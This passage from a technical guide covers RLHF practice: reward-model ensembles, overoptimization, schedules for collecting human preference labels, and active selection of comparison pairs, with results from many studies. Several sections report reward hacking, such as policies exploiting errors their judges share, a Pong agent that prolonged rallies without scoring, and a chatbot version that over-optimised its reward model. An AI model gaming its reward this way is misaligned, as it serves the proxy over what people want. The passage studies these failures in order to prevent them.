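Another option is to average several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this helped in experiments with simulated labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human-annotated preferences, draws a more cautious conclusion and describes several exploits that ensembles failed to prevent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the difference. Averaging $n$ reward models multiplies their independent error by $1/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves their shared error unchanged. Suppose each model has an independent error of 1 and a shared error of 0.5. The typical error is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$ for a single model and $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.25} \approx 0.67$ for five, and no number of models will bring it below 0.5.

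With longer training, a policy tends to exploit the errors that its judges share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgement of several language models first became more accurate at grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy then declined while the combined reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge.

Old labels can also be made to go further. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model partway through training and give more weight to the pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. With $\pi$ for the current policy and $\rho$ for the starting model, the weight of a pair is

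$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)\,\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

If both responses have become ten times as probable, the pair counts a hundred times as much. For long responses, these ratios become so extreme that a few pairs would dominate, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns even a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. With no new labels, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

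In a separate single run, about two thirds of the gain came from moving the reference point for the KL penalty, which let the policy move further, rather than from these mild weights. Ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point raised that to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't recover information about responses that don't appear in the data. If the longest labelled answer has 100 words, giving it more weight doesn't show how people would judge one with 400.

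Waiting too long to collect fresh labels can be risky, because they don't necessarily fix a policy that has already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy in each round, the policy failed to recover even with a newly trained reward model, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable approach. Trainers who would rather not restart should at least save earlier versions of the policy, so they can go back to one from before the decline.

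## How often to return to the annotators

Labels become outdated as the policy changes, so trainers have to decide when to collect them. They can collect everything at the start, return for more labels between rounds of training, or keep annotators working while the policy trains. Returning more often keeps the reward model closer to the policy, but it leaves less time to catch careless annotators and faulty code.

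### Offline, batched and online collection

In offline collection, annotators compare responses from the starting model, engineers fit one reward model to all the labels, and the policy trains against that reward model for the whole run. The annotators finish before training starts, so the engineers can take weeks to check the labels. If a training run fails, they can repeat it on the same data.

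Batched collection starts the same way, with a smaller first batch. After training the policy against the first reward model, engineers have annotators compare the new policy's responses, fit another reward model to all the labels so far, and train the policy again. The software is no more complicated than for offline collection, because only one stage runs at a time. Each round adds delay, however, because labelling, checking, training and evaluation all take time.

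In online collection, the policy trains while annotators judge its recent responses and the reward model learns from their judgements within hours or minutes. This gives the most up-to-date labels, but a few hours of slow annotation can hold up the whole training run.

Researchers use "offline" and "online" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of judgements and training, and called this "offline". Bai and colleagues collected batches weekly and called this "online". Both methods are batched collection as defined here, because both projects returned to annotators between rounds of training. In work on DPO, "online" often means only that the policy writes new responses during training, and another model may do all the judging.

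### Labelling quickly, then slowing down

A policy usually changes fastest early in training, when a poor reward model can send it in the wrong direction. The two best-documented online schedules therefore collected more labels at the start than later.

For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of the comparisons from a policy that moved at random. After $T$ frames of training, they collected further labels at a rate proportional to

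$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. Summed over time, this gives a number of labels proportional to $\log(1 + T/2{,}000{,}000)$ in the first $T$ frames of training. If a run lasts 14 million frames and uses 700 labels, 175 are collected before training, 175 during the first 2 million frames, 175 during the next 4 million, and 175 during the last 8 million.

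The Atari schedule had the same shape but declined more slowly, with 5 million frames in place of 2 million. It began with 500 comparisons out of 5,500. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence as the total grew.

Contractors gave labels at uneven rates instead of following the curve exactly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this had concentrated labels on narrow parts of the agents' experience, and they attributed one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who had departed from the usual schedule.

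Ziegler and colleagues set a minimum number of labels for each point in training. With $N_0$ labels before training, $N$ labels in total and $M$ episodes, they required

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^2\right)$$

labels before episode $n$. The labelling rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the end. As an illustration, take $N_0 = 15{,}000$ and $N = 60{,}000$, with the 2 million episodes that they used.

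| Training completed | Episodes | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15,000 |
| 25% | 500,000 | 34,688 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 48,750 |
| 75% | 1,500,000 | 57,188 |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 60,000 |

Four fifths of the labels arrive by halfway, and the last quarter of training adds fewer than 3,000.

Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model before the first episode and refitted it 19 times, after equal numbers of new labels. Because labels arrived faster at the start, about half of the refits came in the first 30% of training. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, while the policy continued training without a restart.

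If annotators fell behind schedule, training paused. To make that less likely, the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them. In the illustration, training initially uses one new label for every 22 episodes, so a label that has waited behind 1,000 others applies to the policy from about 22,000 episodes earlier. That delay is only 1% of the run, so the labels are still fairly up to date.

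The schedule requires many annotators at short notice. Suppose the policy writes 10 responses a second, so training takes a little over two days, and an annotator takes two minutes to choose among four summaries. At the start, training needs 27 labels a minute, which requires 54 annotators working at once, day and night. Halfway through it needs 27 annotators, and by the end almost none. If a company can supply only 20 at a time, expensive computers will sit idle for much of the run.

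### What later labels add

When Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent using only labels gathered at the start, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the game's true reward, and the agent optimised that part.

This result probably overstates the problem for language models. The early clips came from an agent that pressed buttons at random, so they showed very little good play. A pretrained language model already writes some good responses, which annotators can reward from the beginning. The Pong test also used simulated labels, so it is good evidence about coverage but not about the problems that arise when people do the labelling.

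Ziegler and colleagues ran experiments closer to current practice. They trained policies on the same number of labels, gathered either throughout training or all before it began, and had three annotators compare the results on each of 1,024 texts.

| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
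| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Later labels made no real difference to the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this might be because those tasks need very little data. The KL penalty may be another reason, because it kept the policies close to the starting model, at a KL divergence of 10 for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

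The summarization results are harder to interpret. The paper's introduction gives the online policy's win rate on Reddit posts as 71%, while the results table gives 64%. With 1,024 posts, both figures are too far from an even split to be explained by the choice of posts, but chance differences between training runs might explain them. Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human labels, and in the same set of comparisons, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. Since doubling the labels can appear to make a policy that much worse, a 64% win rate for online collection is encouraging but not conclusive.

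Automatic scores do not show clearly whether online collection produces better summaries. It raised the average ROUGE score on news articles from 25.6 to 28.7, but Ziegler and colleagues warned that this gap could be largely noise. On Reddit posts the scores were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.2. The annotators who judged the policies also came from the same workforce that had rewarded copied sentences, so their votes may partly reflect that preference. However, when the researchers read the summaries themselves, they found that the offline policy's were often inaccurate, which is a fault whether or not readers prefer copied sentences.

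In a controlled test for a general assistant, Bai and colleagues gave annotators newly trained policies roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the earlier data and trained new reward models and policies. The final policies were clearly better than those trained without the weekly data, but they had also learned from about 20% more comparisons and used better training settings.

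The controlled test removed both advantages. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the earliest assistant. The other learned from the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from that assistant, rejection sampling and the weekly policies. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

That is good evidence that a fixed number of labels is more useful when some of them cover better responses. It is weaker evidence for the value of weekly updates in particular, because the rejection-sampling data could account for part of the gain and Bai and colleagues did not test a slower schedule. The annotators also changed over the project and probably improved, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The two runs also differed in their prompts, because each policy trained on prompts drawn from its own set of comparisons.

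### New responses without new human labels

With offline collection, PPO still trains the policy on new responses that no person has judged, whereas DPO trains only on labelled pairs. Moving from offline to online DPO therefore changes where the responses come from, and may not involve annotators.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online methods. Neither the range of responses in the offline data nor their quality could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing good ones, while online training had the opposite effect. This is a reason to train a policy on its own responses, however often new human labels are collected.

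Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a sense of the possible saving in *LIONs*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO on existing preference pairs, about two thirds of which came from datasets with human labels. For the online runs, they started from the model trained on 10,000 of those pairs, had it write five responses to each new prompt, and trained it on the best and worst of the five, as chosen by an existing ranking model called Pair-RM. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 500 difficult prompts.

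| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.8% |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7% |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 1,000 online | 12.7% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 5,000 online | 13.4% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 10,000 online | 14.6% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that 10,000 online samples were comparable to 100,000 offline ones. But the online stage followed training on 10,000 offline pairs, so the comparison is between 20,000 and 100,000, a fivefold saving. Even that is uncertain, because a win rate near 14% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, almost as large as the gain from the online stage. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the online stage brought no improvement, while the larger offline set brought a small one.

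People supplied none of the online judgements, so the result does not show that 10,000 fresh human labels can replace 100,000 old ones. The offline pairs were also further from the policy than in ordinary offline collection, since many different models had written them. But the experiment does suggest that trainers can save money by using an existing reward model to judge the policy's new responses while it is still reliable on them, and returning to the annotators when it stops being reliable.

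### Why researchers moved to batches

Ziegler and colleagues advised against online collection, even though it gave them their best summaries. Their system had to collect labels, fit reward models and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of these could break the whole run. It was also hard to improve one part at a time because the others kept changing. They often had to switch a job to offline training to find and fix a fault, then switch it back.

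Quality control was even harder, because the company supplying the labels had to check its workers while their answers were already being used in training. By the time it identified a poor annotator, the reward model might have learned from that person's work. Some declines in quality were noticed only after training had finished, or long after. With a batch, poor labels do much less damage if they are caught, because the trainers can remove them before fitting anything.

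Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, as a middle ground between collecting them all before training and collecting them continuously during it. Labels could take far longer to arrive than in continuous collection, engineers could work on the reward model separately, and the policy would still receive corrections based on its own responses. Because human labels are expensive, there are few of them, and refitting the reward model to all of them takes little computation. Ziegler and colleagues also cited 2016 work on dialogue in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulations.

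Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice in the next summarisation project. They returned to annotators several times and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. The published label counts for each reward model show how the data grew.

| Reward model | New labels | Total labels | New labels that include a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
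| 1 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 0 |
| 2 | 31,100 | 41,900 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,200 | 47,100 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 17,600 | 64,700 | 12,100 |

Only about 23% of the final labels were for text from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and most of those arrived in the last batch. Many of the others compared summaries from supervised models with each other or with summaries written by people. Some included a summary that an earlier reward model had scored highest out of several. Selecting summaries this way is a quick way to find out what a reward model overrates, because it produces optimised responses without a training run.

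Stiennon and colleagues did not choose these sources systematically and thought a simpler approach could probably reproduce their results. They also never compared their schedule with purely offline collection, so the table shows one mix that worked but not which mix is best. Still, it suggests that a project can succeed when a minority of the labelled samples come from the current policy. Keeping the older labels is sensible in any case, because the reward model must still detect faults that the policy no longer makes.

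Collecting labels in batches takes extra computing that online collection can avoid. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared offline, batched and online collection for a 9-billion-parameter model. In the batched version, after every 25,600 labels, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their original starting points on everything collected so far. They note that shorter intervals give larger gains over offline collection but require more training runs.

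The extra training is easy to estimate. If trainers divide $N$ labels into $k$ equal batches and start again after each one, the total number of labels processed is

$$\frac{N}{k}(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{N(k+1)}{2}$$

Collecting 200,000 labels in batches of 25,600 takes about eight rounds. If each round retrains on all the labels collected so far, training processes about 4.5 times as many labels as a single offline run. With a hundred rounds, it would process about 50 times as many. Asghari and colleagues avoided this repetition in their online version by making small updates to both models after every 64 labels.

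Both the batched and the online versions did much better than offline collection. But a reward model supplied all the labels, so there were no delays, tired annotators or misunderstood instructions. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of fresh labels without the practical problems that had led Ziegler and colleagues to give up online collection. Asghari and colleagues also found that, even with frequent labels, existing online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and they had to change the update rule to prevent this.

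### Weekly deliveries and monthly models

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems rarely stop after a single pass and keep updating the preference data, reward models and test prompts. Lambert gives the example of Meta's openly released language model Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

Annotation contracts encourage collecting labels in rounds. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering labels weekly for six weeks. Part of the first weeks is spent agreeing on what good labels look like, so trainers expect to discard more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

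Six weekly deliveries of labels give fewer than six full rounds of learning. Suppose annotators label for a week, and the trainers then need another week to check the labels, train a policy and evaluate it. The policy trained on the first week's labels is ready at the start of week 3. If annotators work without a break, a third of the labels are for the starting model's outputs, and those collected in week 6 are for outputs from a policy trained on only the first four weeks' labels. If annotators wait for each new policy instead, they work in only three of the six weeks.

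A team may not be able to wait, because companies that supply annotators plan their work weeks or months ahead, particularly for specialists in mathematics and programming. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline can reach the last weeks of a contract still collecting responses from a model it doesn't trust. Labels often become outdated if the team can't use them promptly. Fixed bookings also make it hard to buy labels when warning signs appear, so it helps to keep a few trained annotators available between the larger deliveries.

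*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period of work, on Meta's chatbots for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. For each version, it gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare replies, updated the reward models and trained a new model. After the public launch, it also tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week. The team aimed to increase how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them, which is not the same as making the replies more useful.

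Each version improved only slightly on the last. Before the launch, annotators preferred the new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The gains added up, and the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

Gains this small take many comparisons to measure. Telling a win rate of 52% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 4,900 comparisons, more than Bai and colleagues collected in a typical week. Detecting the rise from 37.4% to 46.2% against GPT-4o takes only about 240 comparisons of the newer version, if the earlier rate is known. Teams that train new versions often should therefore compare them with a fixed model and judge progress over several rounds.

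Version 12 also showed what can happen when a round goes too far. On conversations from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, the measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%, and the measure of how many people used it barely changed.

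In response, Nie and colleagues now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement improved again. Such a limit ties the length of a round to how much the policy has changed, which makes more sense than a fixed number of days. However, the numbers come mostly from one failure, and another team would have to find its own numbers.

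### Choosing the interval

A practical round has to last long enough for trainers to find bad labels and collect enough new ones to change the reward model noticeably. The longest safe round depends on how soon the policy starts to exploit the reward model, which varies with the task. A model learning to write happier sentences may need only one batch of labels, while a general-purpose assistant probably needs several.

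For a first project with 20,000 labels, a reasonable plan would be to collect 8,000 on the starting model's responses and the rest in three batches of 4,000. The first batch has to be fairly large because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Later batches can be smaller, since each reward model also learns from all the earlier labels. Returning to the annotators three times also fits the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, in which the gains levelled off after three rounds.

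Trainers should keep the dates flexible, collecting a batch earlier if the reward model shows signs of becoming outdated and later if it doesn't. Each batch should also include responses from several versions of the policy. Bai and colleagues did this because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so annotators who see only the latest version may find little difference between the responses they compare.

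## Choosing which responses to compare

A policy can generate dozens of responses to a prompt, but annotators usually compare only a few. The simplest approach is to pick two at random, although responses from the same policy are often so similar that the annotator is choosing between two versions of one answer. In active selection, developers generate more responses than annotators will see, then show them the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most.

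### Comparisons that teach nothing

Asghari and colleagues, whose experiments on the timing of labels also tested active selection, give an example. A prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce and melons is positive or negative. If the two responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", they give the same answer, so the annotator's label is close to random. If they are "positive" and "Neutral.", the label shows which reading people prefer.

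A label also adds little when the reward model can already predict it. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, almost every annotator will choose the first, and a reward model with any training will predict that choice.

Finding the useful pairs in advance is harder, because a single reward model can predict an even split for two reasons. The responses may be equally good, or the model may not have learned which is better. Several reward models trained separately, called an ensemble, can distinguish these cases, because their predictions tend to agree when the labels were enough to learn annotators' preferences and to differ otherwise. The table illustrates this with three reward models, each predicting the chance that annotators will prefer the first response.

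| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| A good answer and gibberish | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% | under 0.001 | under 0.01 bits |
| "Positive" and "neutral" | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.19 bits |

The last column shows how much one label is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. With $p_i$ for the prediction of model $i$, $\bar p$ for the average of the $m$ predictions, and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, it equals

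$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the annotator prefers "positive", the model that predicted 80% becomes four times as credible as the one that predicted 20%. Labelling the two wordings would leave all three models equally credible. Most selection methods use the variance of the predictions, which is easier to calculate and usually picks similar pairs.

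### Three reward models for robots and games

Christiano and colleagues, working on games and robots, used an ensemble of three reward models. They trained each on a different random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so each sample left out about 37% of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had all three models predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. The extra pairs took almost no extra work because the agent had already produced the clips.

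To check whether their method of choosing pairs helped, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with pairs chosen by the method than with random ones. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and wrote that the choice should ideally depend on how much the answer is expected to improve what the agent does.

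The ensemble's small size may be part of the explanation. If predictions follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three models has a standard error as large as the variance itself, so many of the pairs at the top of the list would be there by chance. The standard error falls to 47% of the variance with ten models and 14% with a hundred. Reward models also tend to disagree about unusual clips, so some of people's time may have gone to judging situations that a competent agent would rarely reach.

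### Searching for the best response

The same problem occurs with language models, because reward models can disagree strongly about two bad responses. Suppose two reward models score four responses to a prompt as follows.

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 |

The two models' predictions differ most for C and D, with one giving a 95% chance that people will prefer C and the other 5%. But both models score C and D below A and B, so learning which of those two is worse would barely improve the policy. A label comparing A and B would help more, even though the predictions for that pair are closer, at 73% and 27%.

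A method called double Thompson sampling would compare A with B. It picks a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that this model scores highest. It then keeps drawing models until one scores a different response highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best available.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this method against three alternatives. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and each method selected two. The first alternative, the baseline, selected them at random. The second favoured responses with high scores from a single reward model, and the third selected the pair with the greatest variance across an ensemble of ten reward models. The labels came from a larger reward model, which the team had trained on human preferences collected by Bai and colleagues.

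Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Picking the greatest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information that didn't help to find good responses. Using a single reward model also worked much less well than double Thompson sampling, so the uncertainty estimates were important.

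For example, on one prompt the simulated annotator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At some point during training, both methods predicted the opposite preference. The ensemble's range of uncertainty still included the correct preference, so double Thompson sampling kept testing it and eventually corrected the mistake, but the method with a single reward model never did.

The simulated labels were realistically noisy: given the same question twice, the simulator gave the same answer about 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators that Bai and colleagues reported. But Dwaracherla and colleagues only measured how well the reward model could choose the best of 100 responses from an unchanged Gemini Nano. Because they did not train a policy, their experiment doesn't capture how old labels become less useful as a policy's responses change.

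Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, trained the policy using summaries of Reddit posts and models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They distinguished between labels from users and from paid annotators. A user who has asked for help should see two good responses, which suits double Thompson sampling. Paid annotators can judge a poor response if their judgement is informative, so for them Liu and colleagues chose only the first response by Thompson sampling. The second was the one whose comparison with the first varied most across the ensemble.

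This method needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as choosing pairs at random to reach the same win rates. Some of that saving came because Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on pairs labelled by members of the ensemble, which added training data without requiring more labels from the simulated annotator.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of selection rules partly contradicts the results with Gemini Nano. Picking the pair of responses with the greatest variance produced better policies than double Thompson sampling, although it showed the annotator worse responses during training. They suggest that a policy learns little from two responses of similar quality. That wasn't a problem in the Gemini Nano experiment, where the labels affected only the reward model. The best rule may therefore depend on whether the policy trains directly on the labelled pairs.

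### Choosing pairs during online training

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined active selection with online training. Their model came from Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, and they used 200,000 prompts. For each batch of 64 prompts, training went as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which can form 120 different pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the choice for every pair, and the simulated annotator receives the pair with the greatest variance.
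3. The 64 new labels update the reward model and the ensemble.
4. The updated reward model provides the signal for training the policy on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on high- and low-scoring ones, without any further labels.

An ensemble of 100 complete reward models would take far too much compute. The small networks instead share the large model's internal representation of each response and add less than 5% to its parameter count. Each has two parts, one with fixed random parameters and one that is trained. On responses similar to the labelled ones, the trained parts learn to correct for the random parts, so the predictions converge. On unfamiliar responses, the random parts still make the predictions differ widely.

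Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | When the models train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two samples | Once, after collection |
| Periodic retraining | Policy from the latest round | Two samples | From the beginning, every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two of 16 at random | Every 64 labels |
| Online with chosen pairs | Current policy | Greatest variance among 16 | Every 64 labels |

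The last method performed best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes partly from fresh responses and partly from active selection of pairs. Selection doesn't fully explain the difference between the two online methods either, because the version with chosen pairs also had a more complex final stage in its reward model, with two hidden layers instead of a single linear layer.

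Choosing by greatest variance succeeded here, although it had fallen behind in the experiment with Gemini Nano. One likely reason is that the policy improved here, so it wrote fewer bad responses for the ensemble to disagree about. Gemini Nano never changed, so its 100 responses to each prompt always included plenty of poor ones.

The update rule that kept online training from collapsing differs from earlier ones by a single added term. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the signal that raises or lowers its probability is

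$$\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $\hat P$ is the reward model's predicted chance that people prefer $y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. If $\hat P$ is 70% for one response and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, that response gets a signal of +0.22 and the other gets −0.18. Without the constant, the signals would be +0.20 and −0.20.

It isn't obvious why such a small change prevents collapse. Adding a constant has no effect on average for responses drawn at random from the current policy, but the training also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which are not a random draw. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine which responses become more likely, and the constant keeps the policy from drifting into nonsense by favouring text it already writes. Saving earlier versions of the policy or lowering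 the learning rate also dealt with the collapse, but both gave worse results.

### A million labels against a billion

Asghari and colleagues predict that the saving will grow from tenfold to a thousandfold, so that 1 million labels on chosen pairs would match 1 billion offline labels. They reached this figure by fitting each method's win rate against the baseline policy with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

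where $n$ is the number of labels. The constant $a$ is the number at which the policy wins half its comparisons, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

The two stated savings are enough to work out how the exponents compare. Two methods have equal win rates when $(n/a)^b$ is the same for both. Moving from the first match (20,000 chosen against 200,000 offline) to the second (1 million against 1 billion) must therefore multiply this quantity equally for both methods:

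$$50^{\,b_{\text{chosen}}} = 5{,}000^{\,b_{\text{offline}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{b_{\text{chosen}}}{b_{\text{offline}}} = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2$$

The projection thus depends on the exponent for chosen pairs being about 2.2 times the offline exponent, and on both staying constant far beyond the data. The offline curve must hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiments used. The table keeps the observed match at 20,000 labels and varies only the ratio of the exponents.

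| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels matched by 1 million chosen labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 times |

Lowering the ratio by about 8%, from 2.18 to 2.0, halves the predicted saving. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Ackermann and colleagues argued that a reward model trained only on the starting model's responses may stop improving well before that. If offline training levelled off below the win rate reached with 1 million chosen labels, no number of offline labels would match that rate, and the saving would be infinite even though the chosen labels were no better than before.

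The benefit of adding chosen labels could also reach a limit. In the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, the win rates of all four methods appeared to level off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their small reward models. A larger reward model may raise that limit, but the formula includes no limit.

A team planning a project would learn more from seeing how much a policy improves between 20,000 and 200,000 chosen labels, and whether periodic retraining with the same number would do nearly as well, than from the billion-label figure. No team will choose between a million chosen labels and a billion offline ones, because a billion comparisons at two minutes each would take 33 million hours, or about 17,000 people working full-time for a year.

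The tenfold saving has much better support than the thousandfold one, but it also comes from a simulation. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the final responses. If that model overrated long answers, for example, a method that was quicker to learn to write long answers would appear more efficient. Asghari and colleagues also give examples in which the new method's answers are plainly better. In a problem about walking speeds, it finds the correct distance of 50 km, while the offline policy makes an algebra mistake. They selected these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples can't show how often it occurs.

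### Close pairs and clear differences

Researchers disagree about whether it is more useful to compare responses of similar quality or responses that differ widely in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that labels for near-ties are the most informative because those pairs are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), from the following month, introduces two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

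For fitting a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula favours close pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two scores and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the predicted chance of preferring the first response. When the ensemble's members differ only moderately, the variance of their predictions is approximately

$$\text{Var}(p) \approx \big[p(1-p)\big]^2\, \text{Var}(\Delta)$$

Suppose $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the ensemble. If its average is 0, the predictions vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If its average is 3, they vary around 95% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The variance of the predictions is about 30 times as large for the pair that is closer in expected quality. The most informative pairs also differ in content. If the two responses are wordings of one answer, every member of the ensemble gives them almost the same score,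 so $\text{Var}(\Delta)$ is tiny and the variance of the predictions is near zero.

Large gaps in quality are more useful when the policy trains directly on the labelled pairs, as in DPO. A good response paired with a bad one shows the policy what to write and what to avoid. If both responses are good, training lowers the probability of one relative to the other, perhaps because of a single annotator's passing preference. Asghari and colleagues trained their reward model on the pairs with the most uncertain labels, while their policy also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

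Close pairs carry an extra risk with human annotators. People are least consistent on these pairs, and wrong labels on them did the most damage in Wu's experiments. Annotators may also judge by something superficial, such as length. If most do, a selection method that favours close pairs would collect more of these mistakes than random selection.

### When random pairs do as well

Active selection gave no reliable advantage over random selection in a test from April 2026. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using AI judges for the labels. They compared random pairs with active preference learning on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Active preference learning first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs from those prompts whose two responses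 differ most in the scores that DPO implies.

With a strong reward model as the judge, the policies won 50% to 60% of comparisons with their starting models, and the choice of pairs made no meaningful difference. Random pairs also remained competitive when models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs.

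This result and the one from Google DeepMind come from very different selection methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Active preference learning uses no ensemble, and it prioritizes pairs that the policy already separates clearly over pairs whose labels are uncertain. Asghari and colleagues had also found that online training without a separate reward model improved only modestly on offline training. The negative result agrees with Liu and colleagues' test of active preference learning, which saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter model but almost none with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the model learned quickly at first but then fell behind one trained on random pairs.

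Active selection did help in one case. On the harmlessness task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on random pairs with a safety-focused judge lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it lost nothing when trained on chosen pairs. The losses with random pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points, because only some runs collapsed. Active selection seems to have avoided the collapses, but it did not improve win rates.

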